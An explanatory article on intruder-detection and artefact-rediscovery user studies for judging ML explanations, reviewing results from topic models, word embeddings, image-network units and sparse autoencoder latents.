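# Intruder detection and artefact rediscovery: two user-study tests of whether explanations reveal what a model does

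## What are the two tests, and what would make an explanation correct?

Intruder detection and artefact rediscovery are two kinds of user study that test explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation is anything that conveys to a person how a model works or why it gave a particular output, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a group of examples, a rule or a sentence. The models that most need explaining, especially large neural networks, compute their outputs using millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have often accepted an explanation after looking at a few examples and finding them reasonable. In both of these tests, participants instead face a question with a right answer, and the experimenter counts how often they get it.

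An intruder test might start with a network that sorts photographs of animals. Software searches the network's internal activity for recurring visual themes and finds one made up of image patches that all show striped fur. The experimenter shows a participant four of those patches and one from another theme, such as a spotted coat, in shuffled order, and asks which is the odd one out. Someone who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time. If participants do much better than that across many themes, the patches within a theme have something in common that people can see.

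In an artefact test, the experimenter deliberately trains a model to rely on something she chose, so that she knows the right answer. For example, she might stamp a small watermark on every training photograph of a truck and on no others, then train a classifier until it answers "truck" whenever the mark is present, whatever else is in the picture. The model's reliance on the watermark is the artefact. Participants, who don't know about it, see some of the model's outputs with explanations and have to say what the model relies on. An answer that names the watermark counts as a discovery. The experimenter can also show explanations of a comparable control model without the artefact and count how often people report a quirk that isn't there.

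### The explanations under test

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI, published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve prominent computer-science conferences, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They sorted explanations into 14 categories by the form in which a person receives them, from decision trees to plain text. The two tests mostly concern attributions, concepts, prototypes and latents, which do not exactly match these categories.

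An attribution is a score for how much a part of an input mattered to the output. For a loan application, the parts might be income and age. For a photograph, they are pixels or regions, and the scores appear as a heatmap over the picture. Scores of this general kind were the most common type of explanation in the review.

A concept is a group of examples, or a direction in a model's internal activity, that should match one human idea such as stripes or wheels. A prototype is a representative example, or part of one. *FunnyBirds* (2023), a paper on a synthetic image dataset for testing explanations, describes a classifier named ProtoPNet that computes how similar patches of the test image are to its prototypes and explains its decisions by showing which patches look like which prototypes.

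A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many learned parts, called latents, only a few of which are active on any one input. Nobody chooses beforehand what a latent will respond to, so researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and try to work out what they share. The explanation of a latent is usually that collection or a short sentence summarising it.

Which test can be used depends on the form of the explanation. Intruder detection requires a group of items to place the intruder in, which concepts, prototypes and latents can all provide but a single heatmap cannot. Artefact rediscovery works with more formats, because participants only have to extract one fact about the model from whatever they see.

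### Correctness and coherence

Correctness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's behaviour; many papers call it faithfulness. Coherence is how well an explanation fits what people already know or expect, which many papers call plausibility. Nauta and colleagues write f for the model, x for an input, f(x) for the output and e(f(x)) for the explanation of that output. Judging correctness requires comparing e(f(x)) with f, while coherence is judged against the reader's beliefs, without considering how f works.

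The review illustrates the gap with a well-known classifier from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also ran a user study on it. The classifier had to tell huskies from wolves, and it went by the snow in the background. A heatmap that truly reflects this classifier therefore highlights snow. To a person that looks like a mistake, because an animal's species does not depend on what it is standing on. A common computed score gives the same verdict. It takes the region H that the heatmap highlights and the region M that the dataset marks as the animal, and divides their overlap by their combined area:

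|H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the regions do not overlap. The snow and the animal barely overlap, so the heatmap scores close to 0 even though it correctly shows what the model relies on. The fault is in the classifier, and a developer who discarded the heatmap because it looked wrong would lose the evidence of that fault.

An explanation can also look sensible but be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, showed that heatmaps for image classifiers can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. When a model answers "bird" and the heatmap outlines the bird, a viewer may accept that as a good reason, even though the heatmap could look much the same for a model that worked quite differently.

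When an explanation seems unreasonable, either the model reasons badly or the explanation method misrepresents the model. According to the review, which draws on Gilpin and colleagues, people cannot tell these two problems apart by visual inspection.

Nauta and colleagues use the courtroom oath to distinguish correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). A heatmap that marks one pixel may be correct, if that pixel mattered, and still leave most of the output unexplained. Marking the entire picture leaves nothing out, but the scores for individual pixels are then probably wrong.

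An explanation can correctly predict what a model will do and still be wrong about why. For example, a developer might train a small decision tree to copy a neural network and report that the two agree on nearly every input. This agreement is usually called fidelity, and papers sometimes present it as correctness. Nauta and colleagues object that it only compares outputs, and two systems can reach the same outputs by different reasoning. They cite a theoretical result by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps.

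### Checking correctness without participants

Evaluation methods are either computed metrics, which need no participants, or user studies. Several computed metrics are meant to measure correctness directly, and their difficulties are much of the reason that planting an artefact is appealing.

The most popular way to evaluate attributions is deletion. The experimenter masks the features with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output changes. If the scores are correct, masking these features should change the output more than masking random ones. The usual objection is that a masked image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the masked features mattered. Retraining the model on masked images avoids this problem, but then the result is no longer about the original model.

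Another check is to scramble the model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it fails, because it cannot have depended on what the model had learned. Nauta and colleagues call sensitivity to the parameters a necessary but not a sufficient condition for correctness, so an explanation that changes may still be incorrect.

Nobody can read the true reasons off a neural network, so Nauta and colleagues describe an indirect test, which they call the controlled synthetic data check. An experimenter builds a dataset in which only one line of reasoning will succeed, trains a model on it, and checks whether the explanations show that reasoning. Oramas and colleagues generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of a particular part, and compared the explanations with the location of that part. The method assumes that the model has learned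 the intended reasoning, so Nauta and colleagues ask experimenters to support that assumption, for instance by reporting near-perfect accuracy on the task.

Artefact rediscovery shares this logic and adds human participants. The review describes an intermediate approach, "simulated user studies", which involved no real users. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced spurious correlations into the data, trained two models that looked equally good in validation, and computed whether the explanations would let a user identify the better one.

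### What people can be asked to do

There is a reasonable case against testing explanations on people at all. Ancona and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues quote, argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what the user expected, and so penalise methods that may reflect the network more closely. This builds the husky problem into the evaluation. User studies are also slow, and small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations. But Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that computed metrics are proxies, best used once user studies have confirmed that people can understand a given type of explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a computed metric can show that a heatmap is correct without showing that anyone learns from it.

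The review also takes its terms for study designs from Doshi-Velez and Kim. An application-grounded study has domain experts do a real task, such as doctors making a diagnosis. A human-grounded study gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essentials of the real one. Both tests are usually human-grounded, because a task such as picking the odd patch out of five is not part of any expert's work.

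Most explainable AI papers do not include a user study of any kind. Among the 312 papers in the review that introduced a new explanation method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% applied some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved domain experts. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a far lower share, 0.7% of a decade's papers. The figures are hard to compare directly because the review covered only a dozen prominent conferences, while the later survey set out to cover all papers that claim explainability to humans.

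The most important distinction among user studies is between subjective and objective measurement. In a subjective study, participants rate explanations for qualities such as usefulness or trust, or say which of two they prefer. Nauta and colleagues observe that such methods usually measure coherence. This is to be expected, because a participant with no independent knowledge of the model can only report whether the explanation seems reasonable. In an objective study, participants perform a task and the experimenter scores their performance. Nauta and colleagues identify four such tasks.

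Forward simulatability is the most common test, with 24 papers against two or three each for teaching ability and intruder detection. Participants see an explanation, possibly with the input, and have to guess the model's output. Experimenters may also time them, or compare their accuracy with and without the explanation. The comparison matters because a participant who can recognise a dog will predict a good dog classifier's output quite well without an explanation. The review treats forward simulatability as a measure of completeness, meaning whether the explanation gives a person enough information to reproduce the model's output. It has the same weakness as fidelity, because a person may reach the model's answer through a different process from the one the model used.

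In a test of teaching ability, participants study explanations and then predict the right answer for new inputs without seeing any explanations. The test also requires what they learned to carry over to new cases.

The review defines intruder detection as a test that starts from an explanatory prototype or a disentangled concept, meaning a learned feature that should correspond to a single idea. Participants see a set of instances and identify the intruder, the one that does not correspond with the explanation. The review lists three papers for this test. One, by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), is on finding visual concepts automatically. *SPINE* (2018), by Subramanian and colleagues, and *Word2Sense* (2019), by Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, are on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The format descends from word intrusion, an older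 test for topic models.

Nauta and colleagues connect intruder detection with two of their twelve properties of a good explanation, coherence and covariate complexity. Covariate complexity concerns whether people can understand the features in an explanation. They assign the same two properties to the test's computed counterpart, which measures how consistently a learned feature matches a predefined human concept, for example whether a cluster of image patches always shows the same part of an animal. These properties fit the procedure, since the participant's answer in the striped-fur example depends on whether the patches resemble each other. Her answer does not test whether the classifier uses stripes to reach its output.

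The fourth task is artefact rediscovery, listed as "synthetic artifact rediscovery". The right answer is a fact about the model that is fixed before any explanation exists, and participants cannot find it just from knowing what trucks look like. The review does count the most similar computed metric, the controlled synthetic data check, as a test of correctness, as well as of coherence and one form of completeness. For a participant to discover the artefact, though, the explanation has to show it and the participant has to recognise it there.

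## How does an intruder test work?

The intruder test began with topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the model represents each document as a mixture of topics. The program isn't given the themes, so users work out each one from the topic's most probable words, such as "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed that researchers assumed topics would make sense to people, and devised two tasks to test this assumption.

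### Word intrusion

The experimenter picks a topic at random and takes its five most probable words. She then adds an intruder, a word that has a low probability in this topic but a high probability in some other topic. The low probability makes the intruder unlikely to fit with the other five. The high probability elsewhere keeps out obscure words, which participants might reject just for being rare. She shuffles the six words and asks participants which one does not belong.

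In an example from Chang and colleagues, most people readily pick "apple" from a list that otherwise contains dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the list is car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they have no basis for choosing and typically guess. The instructions told participants to consider what the words mean and to ignore grammar and spelling. The researchers also removed proper nouns from the documents, because early trials had required too much general knowledge.

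The score is called model precision, and it is the share of participants who pick the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω)

S is the number of participants, iₛ is the word that participant s picks, and ω is the intruder. The term 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. If 7 out of 8 participants find the intruder, model precision is 0.875, compared with a chance level of 1/6, or about 0.17. Eight people guessing independently would do at least that well on about one topic in 41,000. A score of 3 out of 8 is much weaker evidence, because guessing would do at least that well on about 13% of topics. With so few participants per topic, an average over many topics is more reliable than any single score.

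Participants can recognise a topic's theme and still score below chance. One topic from a model of New York Times articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants saw the political theme and picked "taxis" as the intruder. The model counted "taxis" as part of the topic, so at most one participant was right, and model precision was no higher than 0.125. A topic with four good words and one stray can therefore score lower than a topic of random words, on which people would be right about one time in six.

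### Topic intrusion

The other task tests how the model describes documents. The participant reads a document's title and first few sentences, and sees four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics the model weights most heavily in that document. The experimenter draws the fourth, the intruder, from the low-weight topics, and the participant has to pick it out.

Chang and colleagues score this task by topic log odds. If θ is the proportion of the document that the model assigns to a topic, then

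TLO = (1/S) Σₛ [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen by s)]

A participant who picks the true intruder contributes 0, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose the true intruder has θ = 0.01 and a participant instead picks a topic with θ = 0.20. Her contribution is log 0.01 − log 0.20, or about −3.0 using natural logarithms. If she had picked a topic with θ = 0.02, it would have been about −0.7. A mistake lowers the score more when the model assigns the chosen topic a larger share of the document. If seven of eight participants are right and the other makes the −3.0 mistake, the document's score is the average, about −0.37.

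In the Wikipedia data, the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high because both people and the model could easily classify it. The article "Book" scored low because it touches on history, science and commerce, and people disagreed with the model about which themes mattered.

Unlike model precision, topic log odds has no fixed chance level, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the model's own probabilities. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) points out that a model can therefore score well while barely distinguishing one document from another. If it gives almost equal weight to every topic, it will score close to 0, the best possible score, whatever participants choose. For example, with θ = 0.010 for the intruder and 0.011 for the chosen topic, the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 0.1.

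### Prediction, automated scores and human judgement

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model: probabilistic latent semantic indexing, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and the correlated topic model (CTM). They fitted each with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 New York Times articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for a total of 18 models. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs. Each job had ten questions, and eight workers did each job.

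Researchers had usually judged topic models by held-out likelihood. They fit the model to most of the documents, here 80%, and measure the probability it assigns to the words in the rest. CTM did best on this measure in most cases. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for example, the words in an unseen article ranked 852nd on average in CTM's ordering of the vocabulary and 930th in LDA's. Yet CTM generally came last when people judged the topics, and LDA did best on word intrusion in most cases. Across the fitted models, those that predicted better tended to have lower model precision.

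Some of CTM's poor results may come from the test itself. CTM is designed to find topics that tend to occur together, and an intruder might come from a topic closely related to the one on display. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this could confound the result, because a related intruder is harder to spot even if both topics make sense. They also suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained, which would explain some of the overall trend.

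Human tests are slow, and researchers soon looked for a computed substitute. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that some scores based on how often words occur together agreed with human judgements of topics. The most widely used is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words a and b is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text. If two words each appear in 1% of stretches and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is about 0.74. If they appear together only as often as they would by chance, it is 0. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

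Topic-model researchers say such scores measure coherence, meaning only that a topic's words seem to belong together. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced topic models built on neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none tested the claim systematically on people. The evidence that NPMI agreed with human judgement came from older models, whose topics often look quite different from those of neural models.

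Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and New York Times articles, preparing the text and tuning the models in the same way for all three. Crowdworkers either rated the topics or looked for intruders. In some cases, one model came out ahead on the automated scores although the human results showed no winner. One neural topic shows how this could happen. Its top words were "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", and its NPMI was 0.456, compared with 0.274 for an LDA topic of "station", "line", "bridge", "railway" and "trains". Most readers would find the railway topic at least as clear. Mycology terms rarely appear outside articles on fungi, so they occur together far more often than they would by chance.

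The fungus topic is also a problem for the intruder test, because someone who has never seen the word "basidia" may not be able to tell whether it belongs. Hoyle and colleagues therefore asked participants whether they knew most of the words and, if not, whether they could still answer confidently. Without such a question, a low score could mean either that the topic is bad or that participants don't know its words. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), studies have mainly run word intrusion on general collections and rarely, if at all, on specialist ones, so there is little evidence on how much unfamiliar words affect scores in specialist fields.

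### From topics to explanations

The procedure also works outside topic models, with any feature that ranks items by how strongly they belong to it. Many parts of a neural network do this. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, and each position in the list is a dimension. The words with the highest values on a dimension serve as its explanation, and they should have something in common if the dimension stands for a single idea.

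*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a version with five words, four of which are the highest-ranked on the dimension being tested. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half of that dimension and the top 10% of another, which adapts the original rule from probabilities to ranks. In the 2017 preprint of *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues used this version to test a sparse autoencoder that converts existing word vectors into new ones with 1,000 dimensions. They applied SPINE to GloVe and word2vec vectors and compared it with the original vectors and with the 2015 method, known as SPOWV.

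For each sparse method they sampled 300 dimensions and gave each question to three Mechanical Turk workers. The majority answer counted, and if all three workers disagreed the researchers picked one of their answers at random. These are the shares of questions answered correctly, with a chance level of 20%:

| Starting vectors | Original | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
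| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

People could barely interpret the original dimensions. The comparison between SPINE and SPOWV is harder to interpret, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE using an automated coherence score from Lau and colleagues but ran SPOWV mostly with the settings its developers recommended. Tuning could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the difference is more than 30 percentage points.

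On the dimensions of the original GloVe vectors, at least two workers gave the same answer to 76% of the questions, but the final answer was right only 23% of the time. They therefore agreed on a wrong word for more than half of the questions, compared with about 42% if they had been guessing. People seem to have found patterns in the words that didn't match the dimension.

Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya's *Word2Sense* (2019) tested word vectors whose dimensions are meant to be word senses, so that "tie" has separate values for clothing, rope and drawn matches. They followed the *SPINE* procedure on 300 of their 2,250 senses. Each question was answered by three of the 30 judges, and the majority was right on 75.3% of questions. They compared this with the published figure of 74.8% for SPINE.

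That half-point difference doesn't show that either method is better, because with 300 questions the margin of error on each figure is about 5 percentage points. The scoring also differed, since Panigrahi and colleagues counted a dimension as uninterpretable when all three judges disagreed. All three workers disagreed on 9% of the SPINE questions, and picking one of their answers at random in those cases could have raised SPINE's score by up to 3 points.

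Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied the test to images in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, explains how a trained classifier recognises a class such as police vans. It cuts photographs of the class into segments of various sizes and groups those that produce similar activity inside the network. It keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group. Each group is a concept, so one might show tyres and another the police logo.

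Thirty participants saw six images at a time and had to find the one that was conceptually different. Of the 34 questions, the first four were practice, 15 used ACE's concepts, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants were right on 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the hand-labelled ones, against a chance level of about 17%.

The baseline here is a set of hand-labelled concepts, which shows how well people do when the grouping is already sensible, whereas the original word vectors in *SPINE* showed what happens when a dimension has no obvious meaning. ACE's concepts matched the hand-labelled ones, but both scores were so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown a difference in quality between them. Ghorbani and colleagues also do not describe how they chose the intruders.

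They also ran an experiment without intruders, in which 30 participants chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class of photographs. Participants judged the concept more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe their choice in a word, 56% on average gave the most common answer or a synonym, so participants can see that segments belong together without all agreeing on what connects them.

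*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) later applied the test to the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on language models, using short passages of text instead of single words.

### What moves the score

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the explanation method is the same. SPOWV scored 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) tested the same method with five words per question, again on Mechanical Turk, and participants got 77% right. The study started from different word vectors, used 3,000 dimensions instead of 1,000, and filtered the vocabulary and chose the intruders differently. The published results don't show how much each difference affected the score.

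The number of items has the most obvious effect, since it sets the chance level. For *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021), annotators saw two tweets from one topic and one from another, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used four passages, and *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) used ten words. A simple correction for guessing with n options is

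(accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

which gives 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.63 with three items and 0.72 with ten. The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, and the "taxis" example shows that they may not. The number of items also changes the task itself. A participant who sees only two genuine members has little to go on in working out what they share, while a longer list is more likely to include a member that looks out of place.

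Combining answers can also raise the score. Suppose each of three workers has a 60% chance of being right on a five-item question, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four items. Under the SPINE rule, the final answer would be right 72% of the time. Model precision, which averages the individual answers, would be 60% for the same workers.

How the experimenter chooses the intruder matters more than the brief descriptions in most papers suggest. In *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012), the intruder is one of the top twenty words of another topic, so it is typical of that topic. In the study for *CRAFT* (2022), which extracts visual concepts from a classifier, 73 participants looked for an image from a different concept of the same class. This is harder than spotting an image from an unrelated class, because recognising the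 general subject of the pictures doesn't help.

One version in *Topic representation* (2018) takes the intruder from the same topic, choosing among the words ranked 11th to 100th. Such a word may fit the theme well, so success depends on whether the other words shown are more typical of the topic than the intruder. This suits a paper about choosing better top words, but it would be an unfair test of whether the topic makes sense.

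The intruder may also stand out for a reason unrelated to the feature. One of Templeton's questions offered "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants", and a participant could pick "devote" because it is the only verb. In a five-image question from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant who noticed either property could answer correctly, so a correct answer does not show which one they used. Participants can also use general knowledge to find the intruder, so *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), which used text spanning several decades, removed most named entities from its questions.

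In most of these studies, participants have to infer what the items are supposed to have in common, but experimenters can also tell them. Templeton tried both, using vectors whose dimensions are each named after an existing word or a grammatical property. The "devote" question, for instance, came with the hint "ant". Participants got 80% of questions right without hints and 84% with them, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.040).

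That difference affects the comparison with SPOWV. Templeton reports a clear advantage over SPOWV's 77% (p = 0.00055) for the version with hints, but SPOWV's participants had no hints. Without hints, Templeton's figure is 80%, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Hints also let participants compare each word with the label and largely ignore how the words relate to each other, so the result depends on whether the label fits the items as well as on whether the items fit together. Running both versions partly separates these two factors. If people do well without a label and worse with it, the items probably have a theme that the label misdescribes.

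## What have intruder tests found inside neural networks?

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute one number, called the activation, for a given input. As with latents, researchers study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most. If each neuron represented a single idea, the inputs collected for it would share a theme.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in several unrelated contexts. One neuron might respond to both cat faces and car bonnets, for example. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons), with overlap between the directions. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so the inputs that activate it most are a mixture.

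A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. If e is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder's first half converts e into a longer list of numbers z₁ to zₘ, one for each latent. Its second half rebuilds e from them (leaving out a constant term):

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dₖ is the direction of latent k, and zₖ is how active that latent is. Training brings the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original while allowing only a few z values to be nonzero. Researchers hope that each latent will then capture one thing that recurs in the data.

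This procedure does not require a latent to make sense to a person. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often judge sparse autoencoders for image models by technical measures, such as how accurately they rebuild the activity. They compared several standard measures with a score based on how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where in an image it is active. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with that score, which is a good reason to ask people directly whether the latents make sense to them.

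### Choosing between two images

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers tested single units of image networks with a task similar to intruder detection. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each unit was a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the picture. Participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

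The study compared synthetic reference images with photographs. The synthetic images came from feature visualisation, in which software starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The researchers included the photographs as a baseline, using those in the dataset that activated the unit most. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no references. In a second experiment, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

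These laboratory studies were small, with 10 and 23 participants. Photographs also had an advantage because participants were choosing between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. If synthetic images isolated what a unit responds to more precisely, as their supporters had claimed, they should have helped participants here.

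Photographs may not show which feature a unit needs, because some features, such as dogs' eyes and dogs' faces, nearly always appear together. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore covered part of a strongly activating photograph with a plain square. They made two copies, placing the square where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other, and asked people which copy activated the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with other kinds, including photographs. All the reference images helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no clear advantage.

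Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest study of this type, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, to test whether bigger networks have more readable units. This seemed plausible because a network with more neurons might not have to pack as many features into each. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

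With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs. On every network, people again scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images.

The 80% accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test images. In the main experiment, participants chose between the photographs with the most extreme activations in the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Participants had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is only a small part of how it behaves.

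A later control experiment casts doubt on comparisons between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) took two of the same networks and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still rule out one of the two photographs by working out what the unit does not respond to.

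In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This is a reason to run an uninformative version of a test even when the chance level seems obvious.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw images that strongly activated a latent, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to be active or described the latent in their own words. The researchers tested latents from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a conventional classifier and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models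 of similar size.

Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which came last on the clicking task, so asking people whether they understand a latent would have given a misleading ranking of the models.

### Four texts and an intruder

To score a language model's latents, researchers commonly have one language model read passages that activate a latent and write a sentence describing it, then have another use that sentence to predict where else the latent will be active. A poor score may mean that the latent has no clear theme, or only that the sentence describes it badly. Paulo and Belrose wanted to leave out the sentence, so they count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which texts activate it, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

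They trained four sparse autoencoders on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each autoencoder kept only the 32 most active latents at a time. Each test question contained five passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Four passages activated a particular latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activated a different latent but not that one.

The researchers highlighted the tokens on which the latent was active. For a latent that responds to months, four passages might have "March", "June", "October" and "May" highlighted. In the intruder, they highlighted about as many tokens as in the other passages, chosen at random, so that a lack of highlights would not reveal it. They used whole passages because many latents are active on several tokens in a row, which a list of single words could not show.

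Earlier tests mostly used only the top-ranked items. Paulo and Belrose instead divided each latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups, called deciles. For each question they picked a decile at random and drew all four genuine passages from it, so a latent could not score well on a few striking top examples alone. The score was the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the deciles.

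Human accuracy on 56 latents averaged 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles, against a chance level of 20%. With the correction for guessing used in the topic-model tests, these averages become 0.56 and 0.73. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven, which the paper treats as uninterpretable. Most of these latents evidently have a theme that people can see.

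The human participants were the authors. They had designed the test and knew what latents tend to look like, so lay participants might do worse. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people on their image task, but matching photographs requires less specialised knowledge than spotting a pattern in fragments of computer code. The authors also saw the same latent repeatedly and could have learned its theme, so they shuffled the questions to limit this.

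Each latent was tested with only 10 to 20 questions on average. Someone who guesses on ten questions will get three or more right about a third of the time, so a latent with no theme could easily be left out of the uninterpretable group. The overall average is based on several hundred answers, so it is more reliable than the score of any one latent or the exact share of latents in each group.

The experiment did not include single neurons, so it can't show that a sparse autoencoder improved on them. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) offers a little evidence from an image network. The method splits a polysemantic neuron's top images into groups and finds a separate direction for each. Eight participants then looked for an intruder image taken from another of the same neuron's directions. They answered all four questions correctly, so people could recognise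 the themes mixed together in the neuron's images once they were separated.

### Weak activations

Accuracy was up to 20 points higher in the highest activation decile than in the lowest, but even the weakest activations gave scores well above chance. Accuracy fell less steeply for latents that scored above 80% overall, which stayed above 75% in their lowest deciles.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that weak activations also distinguish single neurons from learned features. It compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. A sorting test measured how well a feature's examples could be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when the examples covered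 the whole range.

Paulo and Belrose also changed the test to check whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages now activated the latent, and the intruder differed only in coming from another decile of activation strength. If a latent works like a switch, with one meaning, its weak and strong examples should look alike and accuracy should stay near chance, 20%. If it measures degree, such as how angry a passage is, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easy. Accuracy should also be the same whether the intruder is stronger or weaker than the other four passages.

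The results fit neither description. The only judge in this version was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. When four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, the model picked out the intruder 51% of the time. With one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. This may be because strong passages closely resemble each other, so a weak one stands out, while weak passages vary so much that one of them often looks odder than the strong one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be simple switches with a single meaning.

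### Do language models pick the same intruders?

Paulo and Belrose gave the standard test to five language models as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones across the 56 latents, so the two largely agreed on which latents were easy and which were hard. On the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the figures were as follows:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
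|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, so its low scores indicate little about the latents.

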